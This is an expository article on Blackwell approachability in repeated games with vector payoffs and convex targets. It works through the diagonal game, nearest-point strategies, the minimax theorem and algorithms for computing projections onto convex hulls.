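# Blackwell approachability and repeated games with a convex target set

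## What is a repeated game with vector payoffs and a convex target?

In a repeated game with vector payoffs, two players play the same game over and over, and each round produces a list of numbers instead of a single score. One player has a target, which is a set of such lists, and tries to bring the average of the results into the target or near it. The other player may do anything. In the 1950s the American mathematician and statistician David Blackwell worked out which convex targets the first player can reach, and the theory that grew from this result is called Blackwell approachability.

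Vector payoffs arise when a decision has several consequences that nobody wants to add together. A weather forecaster can keep one running error for days with a 30 per cent forecast and another for days with a 70 per cent forecast, and will want both to be small at once. An investor can compare her results with those of a hundred fixed portfolios, which gives a vector with a hundred entries, each equal to a portfolio's result minus hers. No portfolio did better than she did exactly when this vector lies in the set of vectors with no positive entries.

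### The rules

In each of T rounds, the player picks an action a from a finite list and the opponent picks an action b from another, neither seeing the other's current choice. The round yields a d-dimensional payoff vector f(a, b), whose length is at most a fixed number L. Both players then see both actions. Blackwell's first account, a talk called *Controlled Random Walks* in the *Proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians 1954* (1956), used a slightly more general game in which the two actions determine a probability distribution, the payoff vector is drawn from it, and the players see the vector but not each other's actions.

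A strategy is a rule for making the next choice based on the record of past rounds. The opponent also has a strategy, and may know the player's rule and pick each b to do the most damage. Since the theory assumes nothing about what the opponent wants, a guarantee has to hold against every strategy the opponent could use.

The target is a closed convex set S, known from the start. The player's progress is measured by the running sum of the payoff vectors and by the average payoff, which is that sum divided by the number of rounds played. "Convex-target game" is a convenient description of this setup, though not an established term. An online exposition, *Approachability in Two-Player Games*, calls it Blackwell's approachability game.

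Players may also randomise by using a mixed action, which is a probability distribution from which a player draws the action to play. Dantzig (1956) remarks in *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem* that a player who sticks to one unmixed action is at a disadvantage in most games. If the player uses the mixed action p and the opponent uses q, the expected payoff f(p, q) is the average of the vectors f(a, b), weighted by the probability of each pair (a, b). *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) sets up the finite game in this way. Over T rounds, the root-mean-square difference between the average of the vectors drawn and the average of their expectations is at most roughly L/√T, because the deviations in separate rounds are uncorrelated and largely cancel. Many authors therefore ignore the random draws and treat f(p, q) itself as the payoff.

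### Convex sets in pictures

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Discs and filled triangles are convex, but rings and pairs of separate points are not. Convexity matters here because averages of points in a convex set stay in the set, so a player whose payoff is in S every round also has an average payoff in S. This fails if S is the two-point set {0, 1} on the number line, because a payoff of 0 in one round and 1 in another gives an average of 1/2, which is not in S.

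The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them. For nails in a board, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. If the opponent plays b, the expected payoffs the player can achieve form the convex hull of the points f(a, b), one for each action a.

A half-space is what lies on one side of a straight cut. In the plane the cut is a line; in general it is a flat surface called a hyperplane. Choose a direction u, meaning a vector of length 1, and a number c. The half-space consists of the points z with u·z ≤ c, where u·z is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add). Now slide the cut towards S from far out in the direction u until it touches. The half-space behind it is the supporting half-space of S for the direction u, and the value of c at which the cut stops is the support function:

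h(u) = the largest value of u·s over all points s in S.

If S is unbounded in the direction u, h(u) is infinite and S has no supporting half-space in that direction. For a disc of radius 1 around the origin, h(u) = 1 in every direction. For the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), h(u) is the larger of 0 and u₁ + u₂, because an inner product is largest at one end of a segment. A closed convex set is the intersection of its supporting half-spaces, so the support function determines the set.

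Every point z outside a closed convex set S has exactly one nearest point in S, called its projection. If there were two, they would be equally far from z, and their midpoint, which is also in S by convexity, would be closer. The hyperplane through the projection, perpendicular to the line from z to the projection, separates z from S. Blackwell's strategy relies on this separation.

### What von Neumann's theorem gives, and where it stops

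Suppose the payoff is a single number that the player wants to be large. The player and the opponent each choose 0 or 1, and the player gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. If the player has to announce an action first, the opponent will choose the other one and the player gets 0. If the opponent has to announce first, the player gets 1. Randomizing removes this difference, because the player can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, and the opponent can keep it from exceeding 1/2 in the same way.

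John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing closes the gap in every finite game of this kind. This is the minimax theorem:

max over p of (min over q of f(p, q)) = min over q of (max over p of f(p, q)) = v.

The number v is the value of the game. On the left the player commits to a mixed action and the opponent replies; on the right the opponent commits first. The equality means that knowing the opponent's mixed action in advance does not raise the expected payoff the player can guarantee. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, restate the theorem in terms of sets, here the half-line of all numbers from c upwards. The player has a single mixed action that keeps the expected payoff in the half-line whatever the opponent does if and only if the player has, for each mixed action of the opponent, some reply that puts it there.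 *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) gives the corresponding result for a player who wants a small payoff, where the half-line extends downwards. Both properties then hold exactly when the upper end of the half-line is at least the value of the game.

When payoffs are vectors, "at least v" has no clear meaning, because neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) is larger than the other. Blackwell instead asked whether the player can keep the payoff in a given set. If the set is a half-space, the minimax theorem still applies, because the condition u·f(a, b) ≤ c concerns a single number. But a general convex set is an intersection of many half-spaces, and the mixed action that secures one of them may not secure another. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) notes that in two or more dimensions, simple counterexamples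 rule out a guarantee in a single step.

### The diagonal game

In the standard counterexample, both players choose 0 or 1. The payoff is the pair of their choices (a, b), a corner of the unit square, and the target S is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Abernethy and colleagues give a version with numbers between 0 and 1.

The player has a good reply to every choice of the opponent, which is to make the same choice. This also works for mixed actions. If the opponent plays 1 with probability q, the player does too, and the expected payoff is (q, q). In the picture, for each q the player can choose any point on a horizontal line across the square, and each of those lines crosses the diagonal.

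If the player must commit first and plays 1 with probability p, the opponent can make the expected payoff either (p, 0) or (p, 1). These points lie on the same vertical line, so they cannot both be on the diagonal. The opponent can choose the one farther from the diagonal, which is at least 1/(2√2), or about 0.35, away. Repeating the same p does not help, because the opponent can repeat the same b, and the average payoff settles at that distance.

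The player can solve this problem by using the record of past play. Within the square, the diagonal is the intersection of two half-spaces: the points whose first entry is at most the second, and the points whose first entry is at least the second. Whatever b is, playing 0 keeps the payoff in one half-space and playing 1 keeps it in the other. The player therefore plays 0 when their total exceeds the opponent's, and 1 otherwise.

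D, the player's total minus the opponent's, starts at 0. If D is 0, the player plays 1 and the new difference is 0 + 1 − b. If D is 1, the player plays 0 and the new difference is 1 + 0 − b. Both equal 1 − b, which is 0 or 1, so D always stays in {0, 1}. The rule therefore amounts to playing 1 in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous action. Here are six rounds against an arbitrary sequence.

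| Round | Opponent's b | Player's a | Running sum | D | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | (2, 2) | 0 | (0.67, 0.67) |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | (3, 2) | 1 | (0.75, 0.50) |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | (3, 2) | 1 | (0.60, 0.40) |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | (3, 3) | 0 | (0.50, 0.50) |

After T rounds the two entries of the average differ by D/T, so the average is D/(√2·T) from the diagonal. This distance is never more than 1/(√2·T), or about 0.0007 after a thousand rounds. The argument uses no randomness and works even against an opponent who sees a before choosing b. However, the player leaves the position along the diagonal to the opponent, because the average ends up near (β, β), where β is the fraction of rounds in which the opponent played 1.

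### Three different goals

"Keeping the payoff in S" can mean three things, and the diagonal game tells them apart.

Repeating the game does not help the player get a payoff in S every round. Kroer (2020), in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*, calls a set forceable if a single choice of the player keeps the payoff in it against every reply. If S is not forceable, the opponent can keep the payoff outside S in any round. Against the copying rule, for example, an opponent who always picks the action the player is not about to pick makes every payoff (1, 0) or (0, 1), both of which are off the diagonal.

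One could instead require that the average tend to S, as it does in that same sequence, where it approaches (1/2, 1/2). A set is approachable if the player has a strategy that brings the distance from the average payoff to the set down to zero, uniformly over the opponent's strategies. *Approachability in Two-Player Games* defines "uniformly" to mean that for any tolerance there is a number of rounds, independent of how the opponent plays, after which the average stays within that tolerance of the set. With random draws, the guarantee has to allow for luck, so Blackwell requires convergence with probability one in his talk. His theorem determines which convex sets are approachable, and the diagonal is one of them.

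The most demanding goal is to keep the running sum inside a fixed set forever. The copying rule also achieves this, because it keeps the running sum in the strip of points where the first entry minus the second is between 0 and 1. The sum may still move along the strip without end.

A player who can make the average payoff converge to the target may still be unable to keep the running sum bounded. Let both players choose −1 or 1, let the payoff be the product, and let the target be the single number 0. If the player tosses a fair coin each round, the average after T rounds tends to 0, with a typical size of 1/√T. But the opponent can toss a fair coin too, and then the running sum is a random walk with steps of −1 and 1 however the player plays. With probability one, it will eventually leave any bounded interval. If only expected payoffs count, a player who tosses a fair coin gets exactly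 0 every round, so anyone making a claim about running sums has to specify whether they are adding realized or expected payoffs. Conversely, if the running sum never gets farther than R from the origin, the average after T rounds is within R/T of the origin.

### Where the problem came from

Blackwell had spent several summers working on games for the RAND Corporation and moved from Howard University to Berkeley in 1954, according to Amstat News' *David H. Blackwell (1919–2010)*. That September he presented the theorem at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam. The three-page printed talk omits most of the proof, which he calls "complicated in detail, though the main idea is simple", and refers to Blackwell (1956), *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, for the details. The *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* received that paper on 14 September 1954, five days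 after the congress closed, and published it on 1 March 1956. Blackwell also studied running totals in a 1954 paper on military games of attrition, listed in the Celebratio Mathematica bibliography, in which a player loses as soon as any one resource runs out.

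## How does the nearest point of a convex hull give a strategy?

In the diagonal game, the copying rule works because the player checks which way the running sum has drifted and picks an action that does not push it further. The same idea works in any number of dimensions and is easiest to see in a game where the player moves second. Each round, the opponent offers a finite set of vectors, none longer than L. The player then picks one and adds it to the running sum, which starts at the origin. The player wants to keep the sum short, and the opponent wants to make it grow.

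In a much-studied special case, the opponent always offers a vector v and its opposite −v, so the player only chooses a sign. Joel Spencer introduced these "balancing games" in 1977, as Bárány (2024) recounts in *A Special Balancing Game, Victor Grinberg's Question*. The opponent is called Pusher and the player Chooser.

How fast the opponent can make the sum grow depends on whether the convex hulls of the offered sets contain the origin. If a hull does not contain the origin, the rate depends on the hull's nearest point to it.

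### The separation property

Let K be a closed convex set and let w be the point of K nearest to the origin. Then

w·v ≥ |w|² for every v in K.

If w is not the origin, the inequality means that the hyperplane through w separates K from the origin, as in the previous section. All of K lies on or beyond this hyperplane, and the origin lies on the near side. If K had a point v on the near side, a short step from w towards v would stay in K, by convexity, and end closer to the origin than w, which is impossible because w is the nearest point of K.

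Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, turn this picture into a proof. A nearest point exists because one can cut K down to its part inside a large ball, and length, being continuous, has a minimum on a closed and bounded set. Now take any v in K and any ε between 0 and 1. The point w + ε(v − w) is in K, so it is at least as long as w:

|w|² ≤ |w|² + 2ε w·(v − w) + ε²|v − w|².

Cancelling |w|² and dividing by 2ε gives w·(v − w) ≥ −(ε/2)|v − w|². The left side does not depend on ε, and the right side tends to 0 as ε shrinks, so w·(v − w) ≥ 0, as claimed. Border (2016), in *Separating Hyperplane Theorems*, finds the same manipulation in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory and suspects that it is older.

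The converse also holds. If a point w of K satisfies the inequality for every v in K, then |w|² ≤ w·v ≤ |w||v|, so no v is shorter than w. When K is the hull of finitely many points, it is enough to check those points, because the inner product of w with a weighted average is the weighted average of the inner products. De Loera, Haddock and Rademacher call this test Wolfe's criterion in *The minimum Euclidean-norm point in a convex polytope* (2017).

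### When every hull contains the origin

Suppose that each offered set V has the origin in its convex hull. Some weighted average of the vectors in V is then zero. Let s be the current running sum. The same weighted average of the numbers s·v is s·0 = 0, so these numbers cannot all be positive, and V contains at least one vector v with s·v ≤ 0. The player picks it. The new sum satisfies

|s + v|² = |s|² + 2 s·v + |v|² ≤ |s|² + L².

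The squared length of the sum therefore grows by at most L² each round, so after T rounds the sum has length at most L√T. The average is the sum divided by T, so it is within L/√T of the origin.

For example, suppose the sum is (2, 1) and the opponent offers (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1), which add up to zero. Their inner products with the sum are 2, −1 and −1, so the player may pick either of the last two. The sum's squared length, now 5, stays the same if the player picks (−1, 1) and drops to 4 if the player picks (0, −1).

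Picking the vector with the smallest inner product is always good enough, so the player needs no randomness, no forecast of later offers, and no knowledge of the weights that make the average zero. The bound does not depend on the dimension or on how many vectors each set contains. *Vector-Valued Zero-Sum Games and Approachability*, an online exposition, credits the economist Rakesh Vohra with the simpler observation that if every new vector in a bounded sequence has a non-positive inner product with the average so far, the average tends to zero.

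### When one hull misses the origin

Now suppose that the opponent has a set V whose hull does not contain the origin, and offers it in every round. Let w be the hull's nearest point. By the separation property, whichever vector the player picks adds at least |w|² to the inner product of w with the running sum. After T rounds w·s ≥ T|w|², and since w·s ≤ |w||s|,

|s| ≥ T|w|.

Take V = {(3, 1), (1, 3)}. The hull is the segment between the two points, and its nearest point to the origin is the midpoint (2, 2). This satisfies Wolfe's criterion, because (2, 2) has inner product 8 with both vectors and its squared length is also 8. The length of (2, 2) is about 2.828, so after 100 rounds the sum has length at least 282.8. The player can reach that minimum by picking each vector 50 times, which gives (200, 200). Picking (3, 1) every time gives (300, 100), which is worse because its length is about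 316.

Together, the two results cover every case. If every set the opponent may offer has the origin in its hull, the player can keep the length of the sum to at most L√T. If even one of these sets does not have the origin in its hull, the opponent can make the sum grow in proportion to T, keeping the average at least |w| from the origin.

### Can the player do better than the square root?

In two or more dimensions, the player cannot guarantee a sum shorter than L√T. In each round, the opponent computes the running sum s, finds a vector u of length L at right angles to it, and offers u and −u. The origin is halfway between them, so the player's rule applies, but both choices have inner product 0 with s. By Pythagoras, the new squared length is |s|² + L² either way. After T rounds the sum has length exactly L√T, so this is the value of the game. Bárány gives this result for the plane and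 notes that the same strategies work in every higher dimension.

On the number line, the opponent cannot force a move at right angles to the current sum. The player can keep the sum between −L and L forever by never picking a number with the same sign as the sum. The sum can also be kept bounded in some higher-dimensional games, such as those where the opponent picks each vector from a fixed finite list and the player chooses its sign.

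The sum can still grow like √T when the opponent's directions are limited. Victor Grinberg asked what happens in the plane if the opponent may offer only unit vectors within 45 degrees of the horizontal axis. The opponent then cannot offer a vector at right angles to the running sum when that sum is nearly horizontal. Bárány proves that the opponent can still make the sum at least 0.41√T long, and that the player can keep it to roughly 0.97√T, so the restriction reduces the length the opponent can force by at most a constant factor.

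The opponent does need to see the running sum to force growth like √T. Suppose instead that the opponent must fix all the vectors before play begins, each of length at most 1, and they are revealed one at a time. A player who chooses signs at random in a suitable way can then keep every entry of the sum down to the order of √(log T), with high probability, according to *Online Discrepancy of Sparse Random Vectors over Long Horizons* (2026). A player who sees every offered set in advance can do better still. Bárány and Doerr (2006), in *Balanced partitions of vector sequences*, quote a theorem of Bárány and Grinberg that if the vectors have length at most 1 and every hull contains the origin, some series of choices keeps the sum within 2d of the origin throughout, where d is the dimension. The sets are the same as before, so the growth like √T comes entirely from having to choose without knowing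 the later sets, against an opponent who sees the running sum.

The right-angle trick also explains what happens if we measure the sum by its largest entry instead of its length. A step at right angles to the sum moves along the tangent plane of a sphere, and the sum gets longer because the sphere curves away from the plane. If we measure size differently, another convex shape replaces the sphere, and the opponent's gain depends on that shape's curvature. Guillen and Kobzar (2026) make this exact in *Online Komlós converges to mean curvature flow* for a game in which the opponent offers n vectors of length at most 1 in each round and the player picks a sign for each. If n is at least d − 1, the largest entry the opponent can force is approximately √(T/2τ) for large T, where τ is the time a cube takes to shrink to a point when its surface moves inwards at a speed equal to its curvature. The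 factor multiplying √T grows like √(log d) as the dimension d grows.

### Aiming at a convex set instead of the origin

Let S be a closed convex target, and suppose that the hull of every offered set contains at least one point of S. The player now wants the average x of the vectors picked so far to approach S. The choice rule needs one change. Find the point w of S nearest to x, and pick an offered vector v with

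(x − w)·(v − w) ≤ 0.

This condition puts v on the hyperplane that touches S at w, or on the same side of it as S. The offered set always contains such a vector. With x in place of the origin, the separation property gives (x − w)·(y − w) ≤ 0 for every y in S. Some y in S is also in the hull of the offered set. This y is a weighted average of offered vectors, so they cannot all be strictly on the side opposite S.

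Suppose the target S is the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2), the opponent keeps offering (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the player starts with (3, 1). The nearest point of the disc to this average is about (2.71, 1.29), and the vector from there to the average points down and to the right. Picking (3, 1) again would break the rule, so the player picks (1, 3), which moves the average to (2, 2), inside the disc. While the average is in S, it is its own nearest point, so any choice satisfies the rule.

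The bound follows as it did for the origin. If x is the average after t rounds, then t + 1 times the new average's displacement from w is t(x − w) + (v − w). Squaring this gives a cross term that the rule makes zero or negative, so

(t + 1)² × (new distance to S)² ≤ t² × (old distance to S)² + |v − w|².

We can first discard any part of S farther than L from the origin, because every hull of offered vectors lies within that distance. Then |v − w| is at most 2L, and adding up the rounds gives a distance of at most 2L/√T. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Playing games with Hannan, Von-Neumann, and Blackwell*, use this expansion for the game with simultaneous moves, where the player must choose before seeing the opponent's move.

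Each action b of the opponent determines a set of vectors f(a, b), one for each of the player's actions a, but the player does not see which set it is choosing from. The player therefore needs a mixed action that is good against every b at once. The minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, and its proof also uses a nearest point.

### The minimax theorem from a nearest point

Payoffs are single numbers again, and the player wants them large. One half of the theorem is easy: committing first cannot help, so

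max over p of (min over q of f(p, q)) ≤ min over q of (max over p of f(p, q)).

If the two sides were different, there would be a number λ strictly between them. Karlin and Peres subtract λ from every payoff, which makes the left side negative and the right side positive. They then derive a contradiction as follows.

For each mixed action q of the opponent, let g(q) be the vector of the player's expected payoffs, with one entry for each action a. Let K be the set of all vectors that are at least as large as some g(q) in every entry. K is closed and convex. It does not contain the origin, because otherwise some q would give the player at most 0 from every action, and the right side would not be positive.

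So the point w of K nearest the origin is not the origin itself, and w·k ≥ |w|² > 0 for every k in K. No entry of w can be negative. If one were, increasing the corresponding entry of k would keep k in K but eventually make w·k negative. Since w is not zero, dividing its entries by their sum gives probabilities, that is, a mixed action p. Its expected payoff against any q is p·g(q), which is positive. But the left side is negative, so no mixed action of the player has a positive payoff against every q. This contradiction shows that the two sides are equal.

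The matching game from the previous section, in which the player gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, illustrates w. If we subtract 0.4 from every payoff and the opponent plays 1 with probability q, the player's expected payoffs are 0.6 − q from playing 0 and q − 0.4 from playing 1. As q varies, these pairs of payoffs trace the segment from (0.6, −0.4) to (−0.4, 0.6), and K is the segment with everything above and to the right of it. The point of K nearest the origin is (0.1, 0.1). Dividing it by the sum of its coordinates, 0.2, gives (1/2, 1/2), so the player's best mixed action in this game is to play 0 and 1 with equal probability.

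Von Neumann's original proof relied on a fixed-point theorem. Karlin and Peres credit the proof by separation to the mathematician Hermann Weyl, in 1950.

### Computing the nearest point

A player who only wants to keep the sum near the origin can compare inner products and never has to compute a nearest point. For a general target S, the player has to project the average onto S in every round. If S is the hull of finitely many points, shifting everything so that the average is at the origin turns this into the problem of finding the hull's point nearest to the origin.

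The offered-set game already contains a method. Let the opponent offer the same set V every round, and let the player always pick the vector with the smallest inner product with the running sum s. Let w be the nearest point of the hull. After t rounds, the difference s − tw changes by v − w, and its squared length changes by

2s·(v − w) − 2t w·(v − w) + |v − w|².

The first term is not positive, because v minimizes the inner product with s over V and hence over the whole hull, which contains w. The second is not positive by the separation property. If D is the largest distance between two points of the hull, the squared length therefore grows by at most D² a round, and the average s/T is within D/√T of w. For example, in the game with (3, 1) and (1, 3), a player following this rule drives the average to (2, 2) without computing that point.

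Gilbert's algorithm speeds this up by choosing the size of each step. The version in *Smoothing Algorithms for Computing the Projection onto a Minkowski Sum* (2018) starts at any point x of the hull and repeats two operations.

1. Find the vector v in V with the smallest inner product x·v. If x·v equals |x|², stop, because x passes Wolfe's criterion.
2. Otherwise, replace x by the point nearest to the origin on the segment from x to v. This is x + λ(v − x), where λ is x·(x − v)/|x − v|², or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1.

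From (3, 1) in the example above, the algorithm finds v = (1, 3) and λ = 1/2, and reaches (2, 2) in one step. It can be much slower, as when it starts at the top corner of the triangle with corners (−3, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 1.5), whose nearest point to the origin is (0, 1).

| Step | Vector v | New point x | Length of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 1.5) | 1.50 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.35, 1.41) | 1.46 |
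| 2 | (−3, 1) | (−0.17, 1.35) | 1.36 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (0.21, 1.29) | 1.30 |

The point zigzags between the two lower corners and moves slowly towards the edge. In general, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε steps to bring the length of x within ε of the minimum. *Smoothing Algorithms for Computing the Projection onto a Minkowski Sum* reports that Gilbert showed this rate cannot be improved in general. For an arbitrary convex set, *Convex separation from convex optimization for large-scale problems* (2016) gives a bound of order D²/δ² steps for a tolerance δ. The game's own rule needs the same order of steps to get within δ of w.

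Gilbert's algorithm is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimises a convex function over a convex set by moving towards one corner at a time. *A Characterization Theorem and An Algorithm for A Convex Hull Problem* (2012) credits Gärtner and Jaggi with a formal study of the equivalence. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that because each step adds only one corner, the approximate answer after k steps is an average of few corners, however many the hull has.

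Philip Wolfe's 1974 method avoids the zigzag by keeping a small active set of the corners it has used. It computes the nearest point to the origin on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through those corners. If that point lies inside the hull of the active corners, the method moves there. If not, it moves towards the point as far as the hull allows and drops a corner whose weight has fallen to zero. In the triangle, the first move is the same as Gilbert's, to (0.35, 1.41). The method then adds (−3, 1). The three active corners now span the whole plane, so the nearest point is the origin itself, and the method moves straight towards it. It reaches the edge of the triangle at (0.25, 1), drops the top corner, and computes (0, 1) exactly, as the nearest point on the line through the other two.

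Wolfe's method always finds the exact nearest point, but it can be slow. De Loera and colleagues built hulls on which it takes exponentially many steps if it always adds the shortest corner that makes progress. Wolfe's own rule, used in the triangle example, adds the corner with the smallest inner product. Disser and Mosis (2026) prove in *Wolfe's Minimum-Norm-Point Method Generalizes the Simplex Method* that this rule can also take exponentially many steps. They convert linear programs, which ask for the best value of a linear function under linear constraints, into nearest-point problems on which Wolfe's method takes the same steps as the standard simplex method. Linear programs that are slow for the simplex method therefore give nearest-point problems that are slow for Wolfe's method. However, De Loera and colleagues note that the ellipsoid and interior-point methods get within ε of the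 nearest point in time polynomial in log(1/ε), which is enough for a player who can tolerate a small error in the projection.

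## Which convex sets can the average payoff be steered into?

A player offered a set of vectors by the opponent can see the set before picking from it, but when both move at once, the player must choose a mixed action p before seeing the opponent's move. Blackwell's theorem identifies which closed convex targets S are still approachable in the simultaneous case.

### The theorem

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

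- S is closed, convex and not empty.
- Payoffs are bounded, so that no vector f(a, b) is longer than L.
- Each player chooses from a convex set that is compact, meaning closed and bounded. The mixed actions over a finite list of actions form such a set.
- The expected payoff f(p, q) is linear in each player's mixed action. If the player tosses a coin to decide between p and p′, the expected payoff is halfway between f(p, q) and f(p′, q).
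- After each round, the player sees the payoff vector.

The theorem involves two conditions, written here with the support function h(u) of S.

*Half-space condition:* for every direction u there is a p such that u·f(p, q) ≤ h(u) for every q.

*Response condition:* for every q there is a p such that f(p, q) is in S.

Under the half-space condition, the player commits first but knows the direction u in advance and only has to guarantee that the payoff lies in one half-space. The response condition requires the payoff to lie in S itself, but lets the player choose after learning the opponent's mixed action. If h(u) is infinite, the half-space condition holds automatically in the direction u.

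For a closed convex S, the two conditions are equivalent, and S is approachable if they hold. If they fail, S is excludable, meaning the opponent can keep the average payoff at least a fixed distance from S in the long run.

Blackwell's main theorem used the half-space condition, and Abernethy and colleagues describe the response version as essentially one of his corollaries. Some papers, including *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, call the response condition Blackwell's dual condition. Recent work often starts from this condition because it resembles von Neumann's theorem, as *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (2026) points out.

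### One direction at a time

Suppose that the response condition holds, and fix a direction u. Consider the game in which the payoff is the single number u·f(p, q) and the player wants it small. For every q the player has a reply whose payoff vector is in S, and no point of S has an inner product with u larger than h(u). Therefore

max over q of (min over p of u·f(p, q)) ≤ h(u).

The minimax theorem applies to this game, so we can swap the order of the moves:

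min over p of (max over q of u·f(p, q)) ≤ h(u).

A mixed action p that attains the minimum keeps the expected payoff in the supporting half-space for u, whatever the opponent does, which proves the half-space condition. Because p depends on u, as it did in the diagonal game, the argument does not produce a single p that keeps the expected payoff in S against every opponent action.

For the converse, suppose that the response condition fails, so that the opponent has a mixed action q₀ to which the player has no reply in S. Let U be the set of all payoffs f(p, q₀) as p varies. U is convex because f is linear in p, and compact because the set of mixed actions is. Since U and S do not meet, there is a smallest distance δ > 0 between them, and some point s of S and some point x of U are exactly that far apart. Let u be the direction from s to x. The vector x − s is the shortest of all differences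 between a point of U and a point of S, and these differences form a closed convex set, so the separation property from the previous section gives

u·y ≥ h(u) + δ for every y in U.

The half-space condition fails in the direction u because no p satisfies it against q₀. Abernethy and colleagues prove the equivalence in the same way, using Maurice Sion's 1958 extension of the minimax theorem.

### When a reply is missing

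The last inequality also shows that the opponent can exclude S by playing q₀ in every round. Each round's expected payoff then lies in U, whatever p the player chooses, and so does the average of these expectations, because U is convex. That average is at least δ from S. The actual average payoff differs from it only because of the random draws, and this difference shrinks to zero at a rate independent of the player's strategy. The player could not prevent this even by learning q₀ before the first round.

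The response condition is therefore necessary for approachability. The next section shows that it is also sufficient by analysing the nearest-point strategy, which uses only the half-space condition. Together, these results give Blackwell's dichotomy that every closed convex set is either approachable or excludable, though some non-convex sets are neither.

The same reasoning gives the exact distance from S that the player has to accept:

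δ* = max over q of (min over p of the distance from f(p, q) to S).

An opponent who repeats a maximising q keeps the average at least δ* away from S in the long run. The player can achieve this distance, because the set of all points within δ* of S is closed and convex and satisfies the response condition by the definition of δ*. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (Perchet, 2013) shows that the player does not have to work out δ*, because the nearest-point strategy aimed at S itself brings the average to within δ* of S in the limit.

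### A two-by-two game

Telgarsky (2011), in *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory*, gives a small game in which the player can approach a convex set but cannot force the payoff into it in one round. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Opponent plays 0 | Opponent plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Player plays 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

If p and q are the probabilities with which the player and the opponent play 1, the expected payoff is

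f(p, q) = (pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Let S be the segment from (0, 0) to (1/4, 1/4). (Telgarsky's segment extends to (1/2, 1/2), but the shorter one is enough.) The player can reply to q with p = 1 − q, which makes both entries equal to q(1 − q). This value is always between 0 and 1/4, so the payoff is in S and the response condition holds.

The half-space condition takes more work. For u = (u₁, u₂), the support function h(u) is the larger of 0 and (u₁ + u₂)/4.

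- If u₁ ≤ 0, the player plays 1. Then u·f = qu₁, which is at most 0.
- If u₂ ≤ 0, the player plays 0. Then u·f = (1 − q)u₂, which is at most 0.
- If both are positive, the player plays 1 with probability u₂/(u₁ + u₂). Then u·f = u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂) whatever q is, and this is at most (u₁ + u₂)/4 because (u₁ − u₂)² is not negative.

For example, in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the player plays 1 with probability 4/7, and the inner product is about 0.343, just under the limit of 0.35. In the direction (1, 1)/√2, the inner product equals its limit, so the segment cannot be any shorter at its upper end.

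If the target is cut down to the segment from (0, 0) to (1/6, 1/6), the player still has a perfect reply to each of the opponent's two actions, which is to play the other one and get (0, 0). But if the opponent chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin, the expected payoff is (p/2, (1 − p)/2), and its entries add up to 1/2 for every p. On the shorter segment the entries add up to at most 1/3. The lines x + y = 1/2 and x + y = 1/3 are about 0.118 apart, so the opponent can keep the long-run average at least that far from the segment by tossing the coin in every round. No other q does better for the opponent, so δ* is about 0.118 here. Testing the response condition only on the opponent's unmixed actions is therefore not enough.

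### The cost of moving first

With the longer segment as the target S, a player who hears q before each round can put every expected payoff in S. A player who has to choose p first cannot, because the opponent can always answer with 0 or 1 and put the expected payoff at least 0.35 from S. By Blackwell's theorem, the disadvantage of moving first disappears from the average payoff when the game is repeated, in this game and in every other that meets the assumptions.

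The record of past play can make up for not hearing q, even though the opponent may change q from round to round and past play need not help the player predict the next move. The player only needs the record to find the direction in which the average has strayed from S, because for that one direction the minimax theorem gives a p that works against every q. Rigollet and Forrow (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, call such a p a "silver bullet". There may be no silver bullet for S as a whole, but there is one for each supporting half-space, and a player with many rounds can switch between them.

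The comparison is with a player who knows the opponent's mixed action but not the action drawn from it. In the two-by-two game, a player who saw the opponent's action first could always play the other one and get (0, 0) in every round. A player who knows only that the opponent is choosing by a fair coin toss cannot get an expected payoff of (0, 0), because the entries of the expected payoff add up to 1/2. The set containing only (0, 0) is therefore excludable.

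### The minimax theorem as the one-dimensional case

When the payoff is a single number that the player wants to be large, let S be the half-line [c, ∞). The half-space condition then requires the left side of von Neumann's equation, where the player commits first, to be at least c. The response condition requires the right side to be at least c. If the two conditions are equivalent for every c, the two sides must be equal, which is the minimax theorem. The player can approach S without tracking past play, since repeating one optimal p is enough. *Approachability in Two-Player Games* extends this to half-spaces in any dimension, which are approachable exactly when the player can force them in a single round.

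This would be circular as a proof of the minimax theorem, because the equivalence of the conditions relied on that theorem. The circularity is removed if the player can approach every half-line that satisfies the response condition without using the theorem. Suppose the player has a strategy whose average expected payoff tends to c or more against any opponent. An opponent who answers each p with the q that is worst for the player keeps the expected payoff in every round at or below max over p of (min over q of f(p, q)), so this value is at least c. No-regret learning algorithms provide such a strategy without using the minimax theorem.

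### What each assumption does

Without a bound on the payoffs, the opponent can undo any number of good rounds. Suppose the opponent again offers opposite vectors at right angles to the running sum, this time of length √t in round t. After T rounds the squared length of the sum is 1 + 2 + … + T, or about T²/2, so the average stays about 0.71 from the origin. Perchet notes that when payoffs are random, it is enough to bound their average squared length rather than every payoff.

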